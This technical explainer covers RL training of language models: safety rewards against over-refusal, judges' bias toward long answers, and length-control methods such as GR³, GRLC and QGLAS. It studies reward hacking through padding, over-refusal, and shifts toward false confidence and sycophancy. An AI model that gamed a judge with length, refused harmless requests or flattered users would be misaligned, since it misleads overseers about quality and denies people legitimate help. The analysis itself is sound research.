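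Averaging the scores stops safety from dominating and so discourages over-refusal, although Chen and colleagues attribute this effect to the minimum. The minimum protects safety. Suppose a refusal to share a pancake recipe scores 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.7 for honesty. The average is 0.6, which is lower than the safety score, so the refusal gets 0.6 with or without the minimum. An answer that scores 0.3 for safety and 0.9 for both usefulness and honesty averages 0.7, but the minimum reduces its reward to 0.3.

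### Did Beacon work?

Chen and colleagues tested Beacon on four models. The safety error in the table averages harmful response rates on three benchmarks with over-refusal on XSTest.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6% | 24.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 43.7% | 24.7% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 39.1% | 16.1% | 6.3% |

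GPT-6 and human annotators gave nearly the same result for Qwen3-8B as the automated safety classifier. The DeepSeek models' results on HarmBench were weaker than the averages suggest. The 7-billion-parameter version still gave harmful answers to 30.9% of prompts after Beacon training, compared with 31.9% after GRPO. The 8-billion-parameter version did slightly worse with Beacon (20.9%) than with GRPO (18.8%), but GRPO made it refuse a quarter of the harmless prompts on XSTest.

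Part of Beacon's lead comes from having safe answers in its training data, whereas GRPO and GDPO had to find them by sampling. A comparison on Qwen3-8B suggests that this does not explain the whole lead, since supervised training followed by GRPO still had an average error of 12.5%.

The ablations on Qwen3-8B removed one part of Beacon at a time.

| Version | Safety error | Over-refusal on XSTest | Safe answers to harmful prompts while sampling |
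|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.88% | 1.2% | 50.6% |
| No stored safe responses | 4.68% | 1.6% | 50.4% |
| No filtering | 5.42% | 1.4% | 50.5% |
| No category-specific rewards | 2.04% | 7.8% | 50.3% |
| No extra KL penalty on harmless prompts | 2.25% | 6.6% | 50.3% |

Removing the filter increased the safety error more than removing the stored safe responses did. This is surprising if all-unsafe groups are the main obstacle, because filtering only helps when the answers already have different rewards. Chen and colleagues credit the stored responses with raising the share of safe sampled answers from 24.3% to 49.7% when added to filtering alone. But removing them barely changed that share when the rest of Beacon was in place.

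The safety errors in the ablations may not be comparable. The full method's 1.88% is an average in which over-refusal counts for a quarter. The version without either protection for harmless prompts has a reported safety error of 2.36%, but its 14.4% over-refusal rate alone would add 3.6 points to such an average, so Chen and colleagues must have calculated that figure differently or made a mistake. The rise in over-refusal without the category-specific rewards is easier to interpret, since XSTest measures it directly.

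## Why training makes answers longer

Policies trained on judged helpfulness tend to write longer answers as training goes on. Much of this comes from judge models, which tend to score longer answers higher. The training loss can also contribute, because the original GRPO divides each answer's effect on the update by the answer's length. Of these two causes, only the judge's preference also raises the helpfulness score, so it can cause padding to be mistaken for improvement.

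### How judges come to prefer long answers

Human raters often favour the longer of two answers. According to a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, raters find complex answers hard to evaluate and treat length as a sign of thoroughness. A reward model trained on their labels learns the same preference. Suppose that when two answers are equally good and one has 100 extra tokens, raters choose the longer one 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that best fits those labels is ln(0.525/0.475), or about 0.1 points, so the reward model learns to score the longer answer 0.1 points higher.

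Early reward models had much stronger preferences than this. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on helpfulness data covering general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD).

| Measure | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between reward model score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
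| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, using the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, using a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The reward in the last row did not depend on the answer's content and was highest at a target length between 120 and 250 tokens. A panel of language models simulating human preferences judged the resulting policies about as good as those trained on a real reward model.

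The panel responded to more than length, though. On WebGPT, the length-only policy's answers averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of ordinary PPO's. Taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but a win rate of only 48%, so training on length must have changed the content too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to write more descriptive ones.

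All three datasets slightly favoured longer answers. When the experimenters rebalanced the WebGPT data to remove this bias, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests that it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, rebalancing only reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.67 to 0.62, so balanced labels don't always remove the preference for longer answers.

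Judges built on much newer models still favour length. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a judge that fails step-by-step instructions if they contain a mistake that would stop the reader from reaching the goal. The judge is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to copy GPT-5's verdicts. In early experiments, making instructions wordier could raise their score, even though the experimenters tried not to add information.

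Chang and colleagues then analysed instructions written by seven models, from a small open model to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They measured each answer's length as a percentage of a reference answer's length, and controlled for the topic, the number of steps and the number of materials. Each extra percentage point of length was associated with about 1.5% higher odds of passing, so ten extra points would raise a 50% chance of passing to about 54%. The increase in odds per point was between 1.2% and 1.8% for every model, even though the prompt had asked for one concise sentence per step.

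This result comes from one judge on one kind of task. The survey describes a similar bias in judges of step-by-step reasoning, which score longer steps higher when the logic is the same.

### A slight preference becomes a strong push

Suppose a reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens, and the policy writes four equally good cover letters of different lengths. Group normalisation gives these advantages:

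| Length in tokens | Score | Advantage | Advantage × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.0 | −1.34 | −268 |
| 300 | 3.1 | −0.45 | −134 |
| 400 | 3.2 | +0.45 | +179 |
| 500 | 3.3 | +1.34 | +671 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longest letter has only a 57% chance of being preferred to the shortest. The update still reinforces it as strongly as if the scores had been 3, 4, 5 and 6.

The last column is a test of whether an update will lengthen answers, which comes from Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*. An answer ends when the policy produces a special stop token. An answer of *L* tokens therefore contains *L* − 1 tokens that continue the text and one that stops it. Raising the probability of a continuing token tends to make answers longer, and raising that of the stop token makes them shorter. If every token in answer *i* gets the same advantage *A_i*, the net push towards length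 is

$$\sum_i \big[A_i(L_i - 1) - A_i\big] = \sum_i A_i L_i - 2\sum_i A_i = \sum_i A_i L_i$$

The last step works because the advantages in a group add up to zero. For the cover letters, the sum is about +447, so the update favours longer letters.

Han and colleagues worked this out for rewards that mark an answer right or wrong, where the sum is positive exactly when the right answers are longer on average than the wrong ones. The same algebra covers graded scores. With group normalisation,

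$$\sum_i A_i L_i = G \, \rho \, s_L$$

where *G* is the number of answers, *ρ* is the correlation between score and length within the group, and *s_L* is the standard deviation of the lengths. The sum is positive exactly when longer answers tend to score higher. In the example, *ρ* is 1 and *s_L* is 112.

Real answers also differ in quality, which weakens the correlation. If quality had a standard deviation of about 1 point and were unrelated to length, *ρ* would be about 0.11 and the sum would typically be about 50. If the standard deviation were 0.1 points, *ρ* would be about 0.75 and the sum about 330. The push towards length should therefore grow during training if the policy's answers become more alike in quality while their lengths still vary.

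AlphaAlign's clipping weakens the pressure toward longer answers but doesn't reverse it. The four letters would get helpfulness rewards of 0, 0, 0.45 and 1.34. If PPO's value function predicted the average reward throughout each letter, the advantages would be −0.45, −0.45, 0 and +0.89, and the sum would be about +224.

Han and colleagues conclude that a policy can't exploit length under GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, since longer answers earn more reward only if they are more often correct. This doesn't hold for judged helpfulness, because a judge's scores can rise with length even when quality doesn't. A positive sum therefore indicates the direction of the update, but not whether the extra words are useful.

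### What the loss adds

The test above gives every token equal weight. GRPO's original loss instead averages over the tokens in each answer, so each token's weight is the answer's advantage divided by its length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the policy therefore learns to avoid short bad answers more strongly than long ones. For example, if two answers both have an advantage of −1, each token in a 200-token answer gets −0.005, while each token in a 1,000-token answer gets −0.001. Among good answers, dividing by length favours the shorter ones.

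Researchers had often taken the growing length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu and colleagues argue that this flaw in the loss may explain part of the growth. They found the same division by length in several popular open-source PPO programs, some of which predate GRPO, although PPO's own formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

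Whether the division lengthens answers overall depends on the group. Suppose two good answers have 300 tokens each, and two bad ones have 200 and 400. Both pairs average 300 tokens, so Han and colleagues' sum is zero. With the division, the 200-token bad answer gets twice the penalty per token of the 400-token one, which favours longer answers. If the good answers had 200 and 400 tokens and the bad ones 300 each, the division would favour shorter answers by the same amount.

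*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) therefore predicts that answers will lengthen most on hard prompts, where most answers are wrong. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, because good and bad answers contribute about equally to each update. It reports a larger effect in GSPO, a related method that limits probability changes for whole answers instead of single tokens. This makes good answers dominate the update, and the policy's answers get shorter.

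The evidence for this explanation is limited. In *R²PO* (2026), wrong answers to 100 school maths problems averaged 281 tokens early in GRPO training and 295 later, while correct ones stayed at 212. This 5% rise may be based on a small number of wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. This fits the explanation, but leaving out incorrect answers also changes training in ways unrelated to the length effect.

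Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length and by the group's standard deviation. They report that it stops wrong answers from growing steadily longer while preserving reasoning performance. Another method, DAPO, gives every token in a group the same weight. *λ-GRPO* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared this weighting with GRPO's on eight maths benchmarks and found that average accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points for each of three model sizes. Dropping the division by length therefore seems to have little effect on accuracy.

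Dr. GRPO doesn't remove a judge's preference for longer answers, however. The cover letters' advantages would run from −0.15 to +0.15, and the update would still favour the longest letter. The sum of advantage times length would fall from +447 to +50, entirely because Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

### A higher score and longer answers

Chang and colleagues' training experiments show how much longer a policy's answers can become. They used GRPO to train models to write step-by-step instructions, with eight answers per group and 1,000 training steps. The reward was 1 if the judge found no critical mistake and 0 otherwise, with an additional reward for numbering the steps correctly.

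The main runs included a reward for staying close to the reference's length. An answer got the full reward of 1 if it was within 20% of that length, and the reward fell steeply outside that range. An answer 1.53 times as long as the reference would get only 0.13. The table compares these runs with preliminary ones that had no length reward.

| Model | Pass rate before training | With length reward | Without length reward | Length with reward | Length without reward |
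|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.3% | 43.5% | 54.4% | 1.01× | 1.34× |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.5% | 48.6% | 67.0% | 1.00× | 1.53× |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, training raised the pass rate by 10 points with length control and 28 without. The 10-point gain is probably a real improvement, because the answers stayed at the reference length and most of the gain remained under other judges (8.8 points with GPT-5 and 8.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro). The Gemini result is more independent, since the training judge had learned from GPT-5.

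The other 18 points are much more doubtful. Chang and colleagues say they are consistent with exploiting length, and their own analysis of the judge supports this. If each percentage point of length raises the odds of passing by 1.5%, then 53 extra points multiply the odds by about 2.2. That would raise a pass rate of 48.6% to about 68%, close to the 67.0% that the longer answers achieved. The same calculation for the smaller model gives 56%, and the actual rate was 54.4%. Length alone could account for the whole difference in both cases.

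This doesn't prove that the extra words were padding. The 1.5% is an association, and longer instructions may pass more often partly because they leave out fewer necessary details. The calculation also extrapolates from fairly concise answers to answers 50% longer than the reference. Chang and colleagues had the outside judges rescore only the length-controlled answers, so the longer ones have no outside scores. Human graders could settle this by checking whether the longer instructions contain fewer critical mistakes.

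### Separating useful detail from padding

Some answers need to be longer. One set of instructions in *How2Everything* for making glazed nuts in a slow cooker omits cooking times, heat settings and when to remove the lid. Another, for selling a share of an apartment, leaves out the 30 days that the co-owners have to respond. Adding these details would make both answers longer and more useful. But a policy can also lengthen its answers with repetition, elaborate formatting or, in reasoning models, pointless rounds of self-correction.

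The difference is easier to see in maths, where a program can check the final answer. Han and colleagues' method finds the first mistake in a wrong solution and treats the steps before it more leniently. Their 4-billion-parameter model averaged 1,279 tokens and 61.7% accuracy with ordinary GRPO, and 1,506 tokens and 65.7% accuracy with the new method. When they also gave the steps before the mistake as much credit as a correct solution, the average length rose to 1,959 tokens but accuracy fell to 64.0%.

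Open-ended answers have no such check, so evaluators compare answers of similar length instead. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers into 20-token length ranges, measured how much the average score rose in each group, and averaged those rises. Suppose that before training, 80% of a model's answers are short and score 2.0, and 20% are long and score 3.0, for an average of 2.2. After training, 20% are short and score 2.1, and 80% are long and score 3.1, for an average of 2.9. The overall average has risen by 0.7, but scores for answers of similar length have risen by only 0.1, so about 14% of the gain is unrelated to length.

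This method needs answers of similar length from both models. On WebGPT, training had lengthened the answers so much that the two models' answer lengths overlapped little, so the 2% figure is unreliable. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained another policy with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers closer to their original length. For that policy the figure was 15%, still a small part of the gain.

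A regression fitted to all the answers can estimate how two policies would compare if their answers were equally long. Chang and colleagues used a similar model to analyse their judge, with length as one of several factors, and AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rates use the same approach. The estimate depends on the assumed relationship between length and preference, especially when one policy's answers are almost always longer.

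Controlling for length can hide real improvements. If a policy learns to include cooking times, its recipes get longer, and comparing them with equally long recipes doesn't show that they are better than its old, shorter ones. A raw win rate can overstate improvement because it counts any extra text the judge likes, whether or not that text is useful. When the two measures disagree, someone has to read the answers to see what was added.

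## Taking length out of the reward

Developers can counter a judge's bias toward long answers by changing the judge or by adjusting the reward calculated from its score. Either way, it is hard to discourage padding without also discouraging useful detail.

We can compare the methods on the following four cover letters, whose invented scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the judge adds 0.02 points per 100 tokens for length alone.

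| Letter | Tokens | Judge's score | Score without the length part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | 200 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Concise | 300 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Padded | 400 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Detailed | 500 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The judge gives the concise letter and the padded letter the same score. An ideal correction would rank the concise letter above the padded one. It would still rank the detailed letter first, because that letter is better for reasons other than its length.

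### Changing the judge

*ODIN* (2024) introduced a reward model with two outputs, one for quality (*r^Q*) and one for length (*r^L*). In training, the sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred, as in an ordinary reward model. An additional loss separates them:

$$L = \left|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\right| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

where *ℓ* is the answer's length and *ρ* is the correlation across a batch. This loss is lowest when the length output follows length exactly and the quality output is unrelated to it. A third term keeps the two outputs from relying on the same internal features. Policy training then uses only the quality output and discards the other.

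People had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The rank correlation between score and length was 0.42 for an ordinary reward model and 0.01 for ODIN, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

But the quality output still favoured the longer answer within a pair. It was right in 82.4% of pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but in only 45.4% where they preferred the shorter one, which is worse than guessing. These figures imply that it chose the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. This may be because the loss measures correlation across different prompts. A judge's scores can be unrelated to length across a batch even if it prefers the longer of two answers to the same prompt, and group normalisation compares only answers to the same prompt.

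ODIN still produced better policies than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Eight students compared answers of similar average length from the two kinds of policy and preferred ODIN's overall. The policies started from Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model.

A developer can also correct an existing reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for a direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to verbosity. They average the representations of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers, and scale the result to a vector *p* of length 1. For each new answer with representation *h*, they remove the part that lies along this direction:

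$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The model's last layer then computes the score from *h*′ as usual.

Fein and colleagues built their test from school maths problems, because a solution can become longer without becoming more correct. For each problem, a language model wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171 words) and a verbose correct answer (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should score the concise and verbose correct answers above the wrong one equally often.

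None of the five reward models passed. The oldest, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance with concise correct answers but usually recognised verbose ones. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and apparently overcorrected. Removing the verbosity direction narrowed the gap in both cases without lowering accuracy on concise answers.

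The correction also carried over to other tasks. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each maths problem and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. For general chat prompts, they built a new direction from similar prompts, and the chosen answers improved on a length-corrected measure for four of the five models. They did not train a policy with the corrected scores, and training is much more likely to exploit flaws in a judge than choosing among 64 answers is.

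### Subtracting a penalty for length

The simplest change to the reward is a fixed penalty per token:

$$R = r - \lambda \, \frac{\ell}{100}$$

With *λ* = 0.05, the four letters get 0.50, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.50. The concise letter scores highest, but the detailed letter now ties with the thin one. The penalty depends only on the number of tokens, so useful detail reduces the reward as much as padding of the same length.

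When the letters' scores are equal, even a tiny length penalty can determine the update, because group normalisation cancels the penalty's weight, *λ*, as it cancelled the weight on Wang's prediction reward. Li, Lou and colleagues (*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, 2026) found that subtracting a length term rapidly shortened answers and lowered the task reward at every weight they tried.

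NVIDIA used a relative penalty to train the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The judge compared answers in pairs and scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness. NVIDIA arranged each group of 16 answers in a circle and compared each answer with the next, which takes 16 comparisons instead of one for every possible pair.

Responses grew rapidly during this training, but mostly in the reasoning, which the judge did not read, so NVIDIA did not consider the growth reward hacking. It attributed the growth to the model using more reasoning to earn better scores, even on prompts that needed little. A judge without length bias would not have prevented this growth.

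NVIDIA's remedy, Group Relative Length Control (GRLC), places each length between the shortest and longest in the group:

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad R_i = r_i + \lambda\,(w_i - \bar{w})$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the group's mean. NVIDIA applied the formula separately to the reasoning and the final answer, with *λ* = 0.5 for each. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer could each earn another 0.5 points only if their helpfulness score reached the group's 80th percentile.

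For the cover letters, which have no reasoning, *λ* = 0.2 is more suitable because the scores run only from 0 to 1. Their rewards become 0.70, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.65, so the detailed letter falls from first to last. The thin letter is the shortest, but its score is too low for the bonus.

The formula measures length only relative to the other answers, so the shortest always gains *λ* over the longest, whether they have 300 and 310 tokens or 300 and 3,000. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

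### Multiplying by a length factor

Li and colleagues multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer. They call the method Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³:

$$R_i = r_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the group's average length. With their setting of *α* = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its score, and one twice as long keeps 60%. A worthless answer with a score of zero gains nothing from being short, whereas a subtracted penalty would favour it over a longer worthless answer. Like any product of this kind, the formula needs scores that can't go below zero, so Li and colleagues first convert the judge's scores with the sigmoid from PAR.

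They argue that length matters less when rewards are low, because the effect of the length factor is proportional to the score. This isn't always true under group normalisation. If four answers all score 0.1, their advantages are the same as if all four had scored 0.9. Li and colleagues leave out groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward, but not groups of equally mediocre answers.

To choose *α*, they consider an imaginary answer with the group's highest score and its average length. Its reward should be at least the group's mean reward, so that it doesn't get a negative advantage:

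$$\frac{r_{\max}}{1 + \alpha} \ge \bar{R}$$

They test several values early in training and keep the largest that meets this condition in nearly every group, for example 99.9% of them.

### Letting quality decide the sign

Even when the condition holds, a high-scoring answer that is longer than average can get a negative advantage. With *α* = 0.3, the cover letters' rewards are 0.512, 0.557, 0.521 and 0.525, with a mean of 0.529. The imaginary answer would get 0.75/1.3 = 0.577, which satisfies the condition, but the detailed letter still gets a negative advantage despite having the highest score.

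Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, propose a method that rules this out. Quality-Gated Length Advantage Shaping (QGLAS) first calculates the advantages from the judge's scores alone. It then adds a bonus to answers that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average of all such answers:

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \lambda_g h_i, \qquad h_i = \frac{1}{0.5}\min\left(\frac{L_{\text{ref}} - \ell_i}{L_{\text{ref}}},\ 0.5\right)$$

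where $L_{\text{ref}}$ is that average length. For all other answers, *h_i* is zero. The bonus reaches its maximum when an answer is half the reference length. Since it is never negative and never goes to an answer with a negative advantage, no advantage can change sign.

The size of the bonus depends on how much the scores differ:

$$\lambda_g = \frac{s_{\text{all}}}{\sigma}\left[0.3 + 0.3\left(1 - \frac{s_+}{s_{\text{all}}}\right)\right]$$

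Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores, $s_{\text{all}}$ is the gap between the group's best score and its lower quartile, and $s_+$ is the gap between the best and worst scores among answers with positive advantages. The method caps the ratio of the two gaps at 1. The bonus for brevity is larger when the good answers are nearly equal in quality.

The concise, padded and detailed cover letters have positive advantages, and their average length is 400 tokens. Of the three, only the concise letter is shorter than that, and the bonus raises its advantage from +0.23 to +0.50. The table shows the advantages under each method.

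| Method | Thin | Concise | Padded | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length control | −1.61 | +0.23 | +0.23 | +1.15 |
| Length part removed from the judge's score | −1.65 | +0.64 | +0.07 | +0.93 |
| Fixed penalty, *λ* = 0.05 | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GRLC, *λ* = 0.2 | +0.39 | +1.43 | −0.65 | −1.17 |
| GR³, *α* = 0.3 | −0.99 | +1.66 | −0.45 | −0.23 |
| QGLAS | −1.61 | +0.50 | +0.23 | +1.15 |

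The three methods that put length into the reward all make the policy less likely to write the detailed letter, and GRLC also makes it more likely to write the thin one.

QGLAS avoids both effects, but it does little to shorten answers in this group. Multiplying each advantage by the letter's length and summing the products, as in Han and colleagues' test, gives +413 without length control and +9 with GR³. With QGLAS, the sum is +399 even after the mean advantage is subtracted, so the update would still favour longer letters. QGLAS can shorten answers only through groups where some good answers are short.

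### Does length control cost quality?

Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning turned off, on chat prompts, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. The table shows the models' scores on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts with an automated judge. Average answer length in tokens is in brackets.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
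|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard-Auto | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

On Arena-Hard-Auto, plain GRPO doubled the length of the larger model's answers and raised its score by 13.4 points. GR³ raised the score by 15.6 points with almost no change in length, so the extra text was not needed for the gain. Plain GRPO lowered the smaller model's AlpacaEval score, while GR³ raised it. Automated judges produced all these scores, and those judges may share preferences with the reward model that are unrelated to length.

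The Skywork reward model is also one of those that Fein and colleagues found to penalise verbose maths solutions. But when Li and colleagues trained a model on its scores, answers to chat prompts doubled in length. The same reward model can apparently be biased in opposite directions on different tasks, so a length correction based on maths may not suit chat.

Weng and colleagues compared QGLAS with GR³ and GRLC at settings that shortened responses by about the same amount. Response length includes the reasoning their models wrote out. Each score is the average of three tests, which cover precise instructions, difficult chat prompts and creative writing.

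| Method | Qwen3-4B, score | Qwen3-4B, tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash, score | GLM-4.7-Flash, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| No length control | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept almost all of the improvement from training, while the other two methods lost between a quarter and a third of it. The Qwen results average three training runs, and QGLAS beat GR³ by at least two points in each. The GLM results come from one run per method.

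Li and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss of quality with GR³, but in their tests it kept answers close to their original length or somewhat above it. In the later comparison, it made Qwen's responses 26% shorter than before training. With a weaker setting of *α* = 0.1, responses were 8% shorter, and GR³ kept 94% of the improvement. The two experiments also used different training algorithms and scaled the judge's scores differently.

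Weng and colleagues then measured how often GR³ changes the sign of an advantage. When they applied it to stored groups of answers, the sign reversed for 5.1% of answers scored by a reward model, 11.5% of those given overall scores by a language model, and 18.6% of those scored by a language model using a rubric. When they converted the same scores to 0 or 1, the average rate was 0.3%, because the scores of good and bad answers were then far apart. The condition for choosing *α* held in at least 99.9% of groups at every setting they tested, so meeting it does not prevent reversals.

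Reversals explain part of the lost quality. In a version of GR³ that set every reversed advantage to zero, Qwen kept 87% of its improvement instead of 75.5%, at about the same length. But preserving the signs was not enough. When Weng and colleagues gave QGLAS a fixed bonus size for every group, Qwen kept only 82%.

Training on the reward model without length control reduced GLM's score for following precise instructions from 53.0 to 40.1, a serious drop that does not show in the averages. QGLAS lowered the score by another 1.1 points. Qwen's score also fell with the reward model, from 29.2 to 26.9, but rose to 33.1 when a rubric-based judge supplied the reward.

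### Does the pressure move to another bias?

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) argues that correcting one bias can make a policy exploit another. Judges have several preferences unrelated to quality, and these are often connected. For example, reward models tend to penalise hedging. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging also takes up tokens, so a length penalty adds to the policy's incentive to sound certain.

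To test this, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO for 600 steps, using the same Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from the raw score and trained four models at each setting. The table compares the models trained without a penalty to those trained with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
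| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The third row gives the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty left confidence and factual accuracy at their original levels, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

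The evidence that pressure moved from length to confidence is weaker. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while factual accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Shorter responses may leave the model less room to recall a fact before committing to an answer, which would reduce accuracy however the judge scores hedging. The penalty was also severe. At the strongest setting, cutting 25 tokens raises the reward as much as two extra points of raw score, which under the Bradley–Terry model is the difference between a 50% and an 88% chance of being preferred.

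The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and a fixed penalty, so it doesn't show that GRLC, GR³ or QGLAS would have the same effect. GR³ and QGLAS weaken the incentive to shorten bad answers, but neither prevents a policy from dropping a useful caveat if including it doesn't raise the judge's score.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test score calculated on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a correction that works from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They construct four starting policies for which the same corrected judge gets identical test results but leads to different outcomes after training. Such tests therefore can't guarantee that a correction will work, though the proof doesn't show that corrections usually fail.

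One published correction fits a curve to the relationship between score and length across all prompts, then subtracts the curve from the scores. On AlpacaEval prompts, this reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within individual prompts, however, the four newer models then favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original one. ODIN's results suggest a similar gap between the overall correlation and the choice within a pair.

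Lamparth and colleagues recommend training a policy with the corrected judge, or at least using the judge to select answers, and measuring the effect on length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness. They suggest doing this with at least two different starting models. None of the 30 earlier works on correcting biases that they surveyed reported enough to rule out a shift to another bias.

Sycophancy can make answers shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, although it did not do so measurably in their training experiment.

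### Length penalties and refusals

Refusals are usually much shorter than real answers, so length control could encourage over-refusal. The experiments above measured quality, accuracy, confidence and sycophancy, not refusal rates, but the formulas indicate where the risk is.

A fixed penalty is riskiest on harmless prompts, because a refusal saves the same number of tokens however useless it is. In Lamparth and colleagues' strongest setting, a 20-token refusal would gain 14.7 points of raw score over a 204-token answer. Training would favour the refusal unless the judge scored it at least 14.7 points lower than the answer.

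GR³ limits this advantage. With *α* = 0.33, a very short refusal keeps almost all of its score and an answer of average length keeps 75%, so the refusal gets a higher reward only if its score is more than about three-quarters of the answer's. A judge that recognises an unhelpful refusal will score it far below that.

Under GRLC, a refusal also changes the rewards of the other answers. If a 20-token refusal replaced the thin cover letter, it would be the shortest answer in the group, and the concise letter's length advantage over the detailed one would shrink from 0.67*λ* to 0.42*λ*. Neither letter would earn the bonus for the shortest answer, and the refusal's quality would be too low to earn it.

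QGLAS gives no bonus to a refusal with a below-average score, so it should not directly encourage over-refusal. It has a different problem on harmful prompts when the judge rewards good refusals. Suppose the policy samples these four responses to a request for help making a toxic gas:

| Response | Tokens | Judge's score | Advantage | Advantage with QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 20 | 0.60 | +0.61 | +1.71 |
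| Refusal with safety advice | 150 | 0.80 | +1.31 | +1.31 |
| Partial instructions | 300 | 0.20 | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Full instructions | 500 | 0.10 | −1.14 | −1.14 |

Both refusals have positive advantages, but the bare one is far shorter and gets the maximum bonus. Training would now favour it over the refusal with advice, the response that safe-completions are meant to encourage. With the settings used for the cover letters, the fixed penalty, GRLC and GR³ would all still rank the refusal with advice first. In Weng and colleagues' training runs, fewer than 1% of the answers that received a bonus were short enough to pass the point where the bonus reaches its maximum, so their results provide little evidence about responses as short as a bare refusal.

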